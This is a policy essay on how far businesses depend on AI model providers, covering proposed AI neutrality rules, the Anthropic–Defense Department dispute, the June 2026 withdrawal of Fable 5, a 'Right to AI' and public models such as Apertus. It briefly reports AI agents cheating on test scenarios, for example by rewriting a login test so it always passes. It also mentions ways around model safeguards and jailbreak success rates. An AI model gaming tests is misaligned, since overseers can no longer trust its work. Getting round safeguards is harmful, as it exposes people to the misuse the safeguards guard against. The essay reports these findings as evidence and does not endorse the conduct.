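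Companies may find agents harder to replace than models. Providers now sell platforms for building agents, and a company that uses one writes its tools and procedures to fit it. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey in which 53 of 162 companies named OpenAI's platform as their main one and only 18 named Anthropic's. At about the same time, Anthropic had the largest share of API spending in Menlo's figures. A company can evidently buy most of its tokens from one provider and build its agents on another's software, so market shares for models are poor evidence of which companies would find it hard to leave a provider.

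Open-weight models can also be hard to remove. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies would need years to remove Chinese models from their systems, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs were arguing for restrictions, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty.

### Similar ability, different behaviour

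These substitutes are useful only if they do the job in roughly the same way, and a million tokens, unlike a kilowatt-hour, can differ greatly between sellers. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

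For the login test, cheating could mean rewriting the test so that it always passes. Gray Swan's scenarios are not a random sample of office work, so there is no reason to expect Flash to cheat three times in five in ordinary use. Still, a startup that replaced Astra with Flash to save money would be taking a risk that it could not see by comparing prices.

The two Google models differ much more from each other than Gemini 4 Neon does from Astra. A company that switches from one Google model to the other could see a bigger change in behaviour than one that moves to OpenAI. To judge dependence, we need to know whether the company can replace the particular model it uses, and we can't learn that by counting competing providers.

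Differences like these also complicate the usual precaution against outages, which is to send requests to a second model whenever the first is unavailable. After the switch, the coding tool keeps working and its customers may notice nothing, but the agent editing their files may cheat far more often. To check for this beforehand, the startup would have to keep a set of past tasks, run both models on them and compare the results, including any shortcuts. This testing makes switching harder, even if changing the model's name in the software takes only a minute.

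### When a model disappears

On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. On July 1, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

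Justin Bartak, who runs the small software company Orbyt Labs, says in *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change* (2026) that he lost one day when a government ban took away his model overnight, but a month to a version upgrade he chose to make. For three months, changes in the models forced him to make a decision about every three weeks or less. A hospital that had to repeat safety checks might have needed much longer than a day to switch models. But if his experience is at all typical, connecting to another model takes little time, and most of the work lies in adapting a product to a model that behaves differently.

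Ordinary technical failures, such as the ones Karpathy called an "intelligence brownout", usually last hours, and a company with an account at a second provider can often keep working during them. A provider can also cut off a single customer, as Anthropic did to the coding startup Windsurf in 2025. Only that customer then has to find a replacement.

Chatbot users can depend on a particular model for reasons that have little to do with its ability. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they missed its manner. Within days, OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to it again. The users who complained had a newer model from the same company at the same price, but did not accept it as a substitute. Their reaction is a reason to give people notice before retiring a model, but a weak reason to call the model essential,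 since people also miss inessential products when they are discontinued.

### Doing without any language model

Many businesses still manage without paying for AI. In July 2026, nearly 56 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI services, up from just over 50 percent in March. More than two in five therefore paid for none, even though the sample includes many technology firms. Some staff at these non-paying businesses surely used free chatbots.

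Businesses that do pay depend on the model to different degrees. The clinic could go back to having nurses write its leaflets, and the programmer could fix the login test herself, but the startup that sells the coding tool would have to close. Going back also gets harder once the people who used to do the work have left. Menlo estimates that 55 percent of spending on AI comes from new budgets, with the rest taken from budgets for software or staff. The new money probably pays for work that companies weren't doing before and could give up again. Dependence is more likely to build up from the other 45 percent, because some of that spending has replaced the people or programs a company would fall back on.

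No event has yet shown what happens when most models become unavailable at once. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could use Anthropic's other models or switch to OpenAI's. A failure at a large cloud company could leave them with fewer choices, because competing model providers rent computing from the same few firms. A government order covering every American frontier model could do the same. A downloaded model on a company's own computers would keep running in both cases, and it wouldn't have to be as good as Fable 5 for tasks such as producing leaflets.

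## Whether model providers must serve every customer

A startup that builds on a rented model needs the provider to keep renting it to them. Most American businesses can choose their customers, and can usually drop one by letting the contract lapse. A few trades have long had less freedom. English courts have required innkeepers to take in travellers since at least the fourteenth century. Someone who reached an inn after dark might have had nowhere else to sleep, so the innkeeper needed a good reason to refuse, such as having no room.

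### From inns to broadband

People often confuse a duty to serve, which means accepting anyone who can pay and behaves acceptably, with a duty not to discriminate, which means giving similar customers similar terms. A company can break the second duty without turning anyone away. American railways did this in the nineteenth century when they gave secret rebates to large shippers such as Standard Oil. Smaller refiners could still send their kerosene by rail, but they paid more and struggled to compete.

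The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 forbade railways to give any customer an "undue or unreasonable preference". Congress used similar words in the Communications Act of 1934, which covered telegraph and telephone companies. Both laws allowed companies to treat customers differently for a good reason. A railway could charge more for a longer journey, for example.

In 2003 the law professor Tim Wu proposed a similar rule for broadband, which became known as net neutrality. An internet provider that also sells telephone service has a reason to block cheap calls over the internet. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, recall that internet providers blocked or slowed competing voice, video and file-sharing services. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission when it adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015. The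 Commission repealed them in 2017 and brought them back in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. California still has its own version.

### What the proposed rule forbids

In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan applied the same idea to language models in *AI Neutrality*. Under their rule, a provider that sells access to outside developers could not unreasonably discriminate among similar customers in access, price, speed or quality. The rule would also stop a provider from favouring its own applications or companies it has invested in. For example, OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, whose software for lawyers uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal startups, and Ramzanali and Rajan say no current law prevents this.

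Providers could still sell different levels of service. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's summary of the proposal, *Net Neutrality for AI*, explains that they would have to treat customers alike within each level. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens for immediate answers and $5 for answers overnight. A startup that pays $10 could not complain about a firm that pays $5 and waits, but it could complain if Harvey got immediate answers for $5. The rule sets no maximum price, so the provider could charge everyone $100.

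Ramzanali and Rajan include a sample statute. Its general ban on discrimination follows the 1934 Act, and it adds several specific bans.

| What a provider could not do | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Bundle the model with a product the model doesn't need | Selling API access together with office software |
| Favour its affiliates when computing is scarce | Keeping its own coding tool fast at busy hours while the startup's slows down |
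| Charge customers for switching or for using several models | Adding a fee when the startup sends some requests to a rival |
| Use private business information from a customer's app to compete with it | Studying the startup's traffic to copy its most popular feature |

Providers would also have to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service and on quality.

Under the statute's exceptions, a provider would not have to serve companies that foreign adversaries control, or those on federal sanctions, export-control or national security lists. It could also comply with laws and court orders. The last exception, for fraud, other illegal activity and security incidents, is faultily worded. It says that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against" such activity, but a provider needs permission to refuse service to a fraudster. Ramzanali and Rajan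 clearly intend to grant that permission, since they call for an exception for misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

The definitions are also broad. The sample statute defines a "foundation model" as, roughly, any AI component that uses computation to turn inputs into outputs, which would include a spam filter. It sets no minimum size, although the case for the rule rests on the power of a few large providers, so a two-person firm that rents out a small translation model would have to publish every discount. The European Union's Digital Markets Act avoids this problem by applying only to large platforms that the European Commission designates. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the Act already bans much of the conduct they worry about, but the Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

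### Windsurf, 2025

The main evidence for the rule is what happened to Windsurf, a company that began making AI programming assistants in 2022. By April 2025 it had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. On May 5, news outlets reported that the two companies had reached a deal.

Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to Claude 3 Sonnet models through the API within five days. Windsurf made the news public on June 3, and some of its users left for competing tools. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan was more direct at a TechCrunch conference on June 5, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic had a further incentive because it sells its own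 coding agent, Claude Code.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf later offered its users more than 20 models, including Anthropic's.

Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the cutoff. They clearly intend it to forbid cutting off a customer for the reason Kaplan gave. Anthropic's other reason, scarce capacity, could be legitimate under the rule, but Anthropic would then have had to ration all similar customers in the same way instead of singling out one because of its likely buyer.

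Anthropic could reply that a company OpenAI is about to own is not "similarly situated" to one with no such connection. The sample statute covers customers affiliated with the provider but doesn't mention customers affiliated with the provider's rivals. If a court accepted Anthropic's argument, the rule would be useless in the case that inspired it, so a final bill would have to address customers affiliated with rivals.

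The argument reflects a reasonable worry that OpenAI could have used Windsurf to collect large numbers of Claude's answers and train its own models on them, a practice called distillation. But Anthropic could have addressed that by banning such training in its contract and enforcing the ban with audits, while continuing to serve Windsurf's programmers.

### A customer's customer

In January 2026, press reports suggested that Anthropic had restricted xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic continued to serve Cursor but blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was one of Cursor's customers. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's role as a gatekeeper.

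The sample statute bans discrimination "directly or indirectly", which probably covers a customer's customer. xAI's case is still harder than Windsurf's because xAI trains its own language model, Grok. Anthropic's terms restrict the use of Claude to build competing models, and it is understandable to stop a rival from training Grok on Claude's answers. Stopping xAI's staff from using Claude to fix an ordinary login test is harder to justify under a neutrality rule. The statute doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

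By May 2026, SpaceX had acquired xAI and signalled that it would probably buy Cursor too, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler. They expect Cursor and xAI to favour each other under one owner. The proposed rule would stop xAI from selling Grok to Cursor on better terms than to other coding tools, but it would not stop Cursor from putting Grok at the top of its menu.

### What the rule would cost

Limited computing capacity is the most practical difficulty. Suppose a provider's chips can answer 100 million requests an hour, but its own applications send 50 million and outside developers send 80 million. If the provider serves its own applications first, outside developers get 50 million answers. If it cuts everyone by the same proportion, its own applications get about 38 million and outside developers get about 62 million. Outside developers are better off, but the provider paid for the chips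 and now has less reason to buy more.

A provider could instead raise the price for everyone at busy hours, which would ration the chips and help pay for new ones. This doesn't work as well for the provider's own products, because the money it "charges" them never leaves the company. Suppose a heavy user costs the startup $150 a month in API fees, and the provider sells its own coding tool to the same user for $100. If the computing costs $60, the provider makes $40, while the startup would lose $50 by matching that price. The provider might still charge its own tool the same API fees in its internal accounts. A regulator would have to examine those accounts to find out whether this was unfair, so the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's description of the rule as "relatively light-touch" seems optimistic.

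The worry about capacity has some basis, though. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for its best chips in order to serve a model developer it had partnered with.

The rule would also limit a provider's freedom to choose its customers. American antitrust law generally allows even a very powerful company to refuse to supply a rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forcing a company to share the source of its advantage could discourage investment, and that courts were poorly placed to set the terms. Supporters of neutrality can answer that this is why they want Congress to write a rule instead of leaving the problem to antitrust suits. Their proposal also lets providers set their own prices, so Goldstein and Salib's objection to price controls applies only in part.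 A provider could still charge enough to pay for training, but it would lose some of the profit it expected from its own applications.

Some providers might respond by selling less access to their models. The proposal applies to providers that sell access to outsiders, so a company that kept a model entirely for its own chatbot could probably avoid it. Startups would then have fewer models to choose from. The statute also lists "version availability" among the practices it covers. A provider that released a new model in its own chatbot might therefore have to put it on the API at the same time, even if it wanted a few weeks to watch for misuse first.

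The public evidence of harm comes largely from two disputes with one provider, and Windsurf had a new owner about six weeks after it announced the cutoff. Supporters can fairly say that startups seldom complain in public about a supplier they depend on, and that slower service is much harder to detect than a cutoff. Even so, a narrower rule looks easier to defend for now. It could forbid large providers from cutting off or slowing down a customer for competing with them or joining a rival, and require several months' notice before they end service for commercial reasons. Such a rule would have protected Windsurf without requiring a regulator to compare every price and waiting time.

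### Carriers don't ask why

A railway doesn't ask what passengers plan to do on arrival, and a telephone company isn't expected to listen for fraud. But people expect model providers to prevent misuse, and criticize them when they fail to stop someone from using a model to write malware. This difference has a technical basis, because providers shape a model's answers through training and can train it to refuse some requests.

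*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. The company also runs software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Finally, customers agree to a usage policy that prohibits using Claude for certain purposes.

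Usage policies can be compatible with neutrality if they restrict particular uses of a model and apply to everyone. A ban on writing malware clearly meets this standard. A ban on building coding agents would also formally apply to everyone, but it would mostly protect Claude Code from competitors. A regulator could ask whether the provider follows the restriction in its own products and whether the restriction would make sense if the provider had no product to protect.

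Even honest policies treat customers differently. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to get the model working for it. Anthropic also offers a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security users. By January 2026, the policy for the Defense Department's use allowed offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic would be unlikely to allow an anonymous subscriber. These differences are sensible, and a neutrality rule would permit them because the customers are not similarly situated. But the provider has to judge who each customer is and what it is likely to do, which carriers normally don't do.

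### The Defense Department and "all lawful uses"

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic for terms close to a common carrier's. In autumn 2025, it told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans existed only in the contract. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used the model.

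Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic's main argument for the limit on surveillance was that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from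 doing business with the company.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. For the majority, the designation depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor would then count as a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contract terms the department found unreasonable.

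On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

A neutrality rule would probably have allowed Anthropic to keep both limits, as long as it imposed them on every similar customer. Anthropic would likely have broken the rule if it had allowed another agency the surveillance it refused the department. The sample statute's exceptions would not have helped, because they cover illegal or malicious activity and the department was asking only for lawful uses. Anthropic would have had to rely on the main rule, under which refusing everybody the same thing is not discrimination.

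The department would have had a strong case if the law imposed a full duty to serve, requiring providers to supply their models for any lawful purpose, as a power company supplies electricity. The limit on autonomous weapons might survive even then, since it concerns what the product can safely do, like the load limit on a ladder. But the limit on surveillance is partly an objection to the customer's purpose, and a power company can't refuse to supply a police station because it disapproves of how the police watch people. People who want to call models infrastructure should therefore decide whether they want providers to lose the power to make such objections.

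Neutrality rules restrict sellers, so this rule would not have stopped the department from buying elsewhere. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose any vendor. MeriTalk reports that it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June. But the designation exposes a weakness in the sample statute, which lets providers refuse companies that the federal government has listed as national security risks. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, an American company could be listed because of its contract terms, and a model provider could then refuse to serve it without breaking the neutrality rule.

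### The models withdrawn in June

In the dispute over Claude's military use, the government wanted fewer limits, but its June 12 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sought to make Anthropic serve fewer people. The order covered only foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Both models went offline for everyone because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

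Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

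Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis for the order. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used this power to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never as broadly as in this order.

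The proposed neutrality rule would have allowed the withdrawal, because the sample statute has an exception for obeying the law in good faith and Anthropic withdrew the models from all its customers at once. The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it did so because it couldn't tell which customers were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to assess users' nationality. Such checks would make another order less disruptive for Americans, but a startup might then have to ask its own users for their passports.

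A government order can harm a startup as much as a provider's decision can. *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*, from the startup advocacy group Engine, complains that losing the models for almost three weeks disrupted organisations that used them. It asks for a predictable federal process, which a neutrality rule for providers would not supply.

Access also returned in stages. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of approved organisations the week before it lifted the controls on June 30. If the government chooses which organisations get access, the provider is complying with that decision.

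OpenAI's position was less clear. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The sample statute protects a provider that obeys the law, but a request is not a legal requirement, so OpenAI would probably have needed the badly worded security exception. A limited release can be a sensible way to look for dangers before millions of people have a model, but it can also give companies that OpenAI has invested in a head start of several weeks over their competitors. A neutrality rule could allow such releases if the provider publishes its criteria for choosing partners and applies them to its own affiliates.

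## Whether everyone should be guaranteed access

A neutrality rule protects a startup that can pay for a model, but it doesn't help people who can't afford one. For some services, governments have also helped people get access. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American farms had no electricity, because power companies saw little profit in running lines to them. The federal government lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. Governments also provide schooling whether or not parents can pay. People who think language models are becoming as important as electricity or schooling often conclude that everyone should have access to one.

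### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane (2025), argued that everyone should be guaranteed access to AI in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, an article for the news site Semafor. He compared AI to electricity and clean water and wrote that lack of money shouldn't exclude anyone from modern life.

He promises less than the comparison suggests. He wants "useful, free AI tools" to be widely available but excludes "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". He also wants safety testing, lessons at school and at work in using AI, and rules that let people take their data to a competing service. Governments would do much of the work, including opening up their data, approving power plants and data centres faster, and encouraging people to adopt AI.

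Lehane doesn't say who would pay for the free tools. At the time, most of OpenAI's users had a free version, which the company paid for, and in early 2026 it began testing advertisements in that version. But a company can change or withdraw a free product at any time. A right normally gives someone else a duty, as a child's right to schooling obliges the state to provide a school. Lehane doesn't say who would have to act if OpenAI made its free version worse.

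OpenAI returned to the idea on April 6, 2026, in the document "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". According to the technology news site DIGIT, OpenAI expects computing power and advanced models to become a basic economic input, as energy was in the industrial age, and acknowledges that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". According to Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, the section on the "Right to AI" names workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and underserved communities. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the document, calls these proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers researchers grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in API credits to develop them.

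The comparison with rural electricity fits badly in one respect. Farmers lacked power lines, whereas in most countries anyone with an internet connection can already use a free chatbot. People with little money are more likely to lack the paid products, especially agents that work for hours and use far more computing power than a chat. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, a paper for G20 ministers, warns that AI could increase the advantages of the largest institutions if only they can afford the most capable agents, and free basic tools wouldn't prevent that.

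### Who would pay

In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the April document is marketing in the form of policy. He says OpenAI asks governments to treat access to language models as they treated access to electricity and the internet, and to subsidise it. In the same section, OpenAI moves from schools and libraries to the energy supply for AI, for which it suggests subsidies and investment credits. Salvaggio objects that governments would be paying for OpenAI's expansion, and that the poor communities OpenAI mentions often bear the most direct burdens of data centres.

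Calling language models "infrastructure" risks favouring the companies that sell them. Once a government accepts that a service is essential, it has to make sure that people get it, and the sellers gain a customer that can't easily walk away. This doesn't show that the need is false, since power companies also gained from the spread of electricity. It matters more whether people could spend a subsidy on any company's model or an open one. If they could, the subsidy would mainly support access, whereas one paid only to companies that build data centres would mainly support those companies.

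The document isn't as one-sided as Salvaggio's summary suggests. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants data centres to pay their own energy costs and generate local tax revenue. OpenAI also proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in firms that use AI. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* points out OpenAI's financial interest in wide adoption but credits the document with a solid foundation of redistributive ideas. Salvaggio worries that the fund would tie social programmes to the industry's success. This seems reasonable, because a government whose citizens received payments from AI profits would have a reason to regulate AI companies lightly.

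Salvaggio also compares the proposals with OpenAI's record. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but California included plans for CalCompute in another law the following year. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state regulating such matters at all. The bill was mostly about safety duties, so OpenAI's opposition is weak evidence of its view of public computing.

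Executives and officials had already argued over federal support for AI investment. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. In November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for loans to buy chips, then quickly withdrew the word. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company didn't want government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout.

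A tax credit and a loan guarantee expose taxpayers to different risks. Suppose a company borrows $7 billion to build a $10 billion data centre. A 35 percent tax credit on the full amount costs the government $3.5 billion whether or not the project succeeds. A loan guarantee costs nothing if the company repays, but up to $7 billion if it fails, minus whatever the government recovers by selling the building and the chips. Neither gives anyone access to a model unless the government attaches a condition, such as free computing time for schools.

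*After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 paper listed on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's page *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud if the investment boom collapses, so that the public gets something in return.

### Regulation, subsidies and public AI

A government could require private providers to offer everyone a basic service free or at a low price. American telephone companies pay into a fund that supports service for poor and rural customers, and they generally pass the cost on to their other customers. A similar scheme for language models would need to define adequate service. Otherwise a provider could meet its obligation with its weakest model, or with one that works well only in English.

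A subsidy lets users choose their provider. In 2021 Congress set aside $14.2 billion to take up to $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households. About 23 million households enrolled, and the programme ended in 2024 when the money ran out. Paying $20 a month towards an AI subscription for the same number of households would cost about $5.5 billion a year. If only a few companies sold good models, they might raise their prices and keep part of the subsidy.

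The government can also provide the computing or the model itself. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, examined the programmes of nine governments, including China, India, Japan, the United States and the European Union. They found four approaches, which many governments combine.

| Approach | What the government does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Pays private firms or arranges access to what they own | India's discounted computing | Dependence on the suppliers |
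| Networked collaboration | Funds universities and research institutes | New York's Empire AI computing centre | Needs large, lasting funding to rival companies |
| State-corporate fusion | Works through firms it owns or invests in | China and the United Arab Emirates | Public benefit is hard to tell from private gain |
| Public option | Builds and runs its own service alongside private ones | Japan's ABCI computing system | Needs sustained spending and expert staff |

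India's government arranged access to computing power quickly by outsourcing, but the suppliers still own the machines. Under its programme, ten companies offered more than 18,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run models, at discounted rates for an initial 36 months. Work goes first to the lowest bidders, which has raised fears that they will supply chips near the end of their useful lives. Japan's government runs its own system and opens it to companies as well as public researchers, but the system is small compared with private ones.

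Sitaraman and Parek think public options add competition and spread access more fairly than most of the other approaches. That is plausible, but their survey describes how governments designed these programmes, several of which were still plans in May 2025. It doesn't measure how many people gained access to a model or what they did with it.

### Apertus, a public model in Switzerland

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released a language model called Apertus (Latin for "open") with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Swisscom (2025), the telecommunications company that supports the project, quotes Joshua Tan in its launch statement. Tan, who leads a service that lets people use public models, calls Apertus the best proof yet that AI can be public infrastructure "like highways, water, or electricity".

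The project was cheap for a model of this size. The Swiss government is financing the wider initiative behind it with 20 million francs until 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*. That figure probably excludes much of the computing cost, because Swisscom separately lists more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, a public supercomputer. Renting those hours at an assumed $2 each would cost over $20 million. By comparison, the government plans to spend 140 million francs over two years to renew its Microsoft licences.

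*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the main training run for the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU hours and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The run used 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk and less than a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Apertus is far more open than most downloadable models. Its developers published the parameters, training code, intermediate versions and scripts for rebuilding the training data, all under licences that allow commercial use. This is close to the disclosure that Cohen wants regulators to require. The developers also left out web pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, including pages collected before the block. To stop the model reciting its training text, they excluded some word fragments from the prediction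 exercise, so it never learned a whole passage in sequence. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this largely worked even for passages repeated 128 times in training.

Apertus's ability is less impressive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, the larger version scored 69.6 percent, while Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size, scored 87.5. Openness can't fully explain the gap, because OLMo 2, another fully open model with less than half as many parameters, scored 77.9. The pretrained version of Apertus beat every other model in the comparison on a multilingual test of common sense. But on the team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, it scored 60.2 percent, while Qwen2.5, a Chinese model of similar size, scored 72.7.

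The developers of Apertus released version 1.5 in July 2026, with better reasoning and the ability to work with images and audio. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reports four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments outside the project. The canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate administrative documents, which helps the canton's migration office keep control of personal data. Liip, a Zurich software agency, hasn't used it for clients because its answers too often go beyond the sources it receives. An engineer at Artificialy, a firm that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

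Apertus therefore suits a translation office better than a programmer who needs an agent for the login test. A free download also doesn't give most people access to the larger version, because they have no server to run it on. In September 2026 the private Swiss company Proton began offering version 1.5 of the publicly funded model to ordinary users through its assistant, Lumo. This gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use, according to *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026).

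Public ownership also leaves a country far from independent. The Swiss team trained Apertus on as many as 4,096 Nvidia chips, which Switzerland can't make. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies the layers of the AI stack where it depends on others, finds several suppliers for them and makes switching easier.

### Should infrastructure be open?

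Deli Chen, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that infrastructure should not be closed-source. The argument is strongest for people whose own government can't regulate the provider. An American regulator could order OpenAI to keep serving schools, but a Kenyan regulator would find that much harder. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, customers abroad had no say, but they could have kept using a model they had downloaded.

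However, Chen's claim is too strong as a general rule about infrastructure. To have a right to water, a household needs a connection, an affordable price and a regulator it can complain to, but not the plans of the waterworks. A closed model could meet the same conditions if a law required them. A downloaded model is no use to a household without a computer that can run it.

DeepSeek also benefits from the principle, since it competes with closed American models by releasing its weights. It doesn't publish its full training data, so outsiders can run and alter its models but, unlike with Apertus, can't rebuild them or check what went into them.

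### Models that developers hold back

Some developers withhold their strongest models because they fear misuse or unintended damage. A staged release gives them time to test a model and improve its safeguards. Publishing the weights removes that option because a developer can't recall the copies.

OpenAI gave the first of these reasons in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over concerns about fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of withholding models often cite this case, since the caution looks excessive in hindsight. But GPT-2's harmless release is weak evidence that releasing current models would be safe, because they can find and exploit flaws in software, while GPT-2 could barely stay on one subject for a page.

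The safety tests on Apertus show why capability matters here. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the larger version gave harmful responses 36 percent of the time when testers used known tricks to get around its refusals. That rate is tolerable in a model whose help adds little to what a search engine offers, but it would be much more dangerous in one that could break into a hospital's network. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it to refuse less.

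Withholding a strong model can also do harm. If the model can find flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital would like to use it before an attacker does. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports wider "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence, which lets vetted organisations use capabilities that the general public can't. A large bank will probably find it easier to pass the vetting than a rural hospital with one computer technician, although the hospital needs the help more. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe either. According to California's complaint, the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental ones that OpenAI had not released.

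A guarantee of access doesn't have to include every model. Governments that promise everyone broadband usually set a minimum speed and raise it as technology improves. A guarantee for language models could likewise set a minimum standard for ordinary tasks in the languages people speak, and raise it as stronger models become cheaper and developers learn to make them safe. Users could still have to pass vetting to get access to dangerous capabilities, with public money to help small hospitals and schools through the process. The best-connected organisations would still have better models than everyone else, and their advantage could grow the longer developers held back their strongest models.

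## Who answers for what is done with a model

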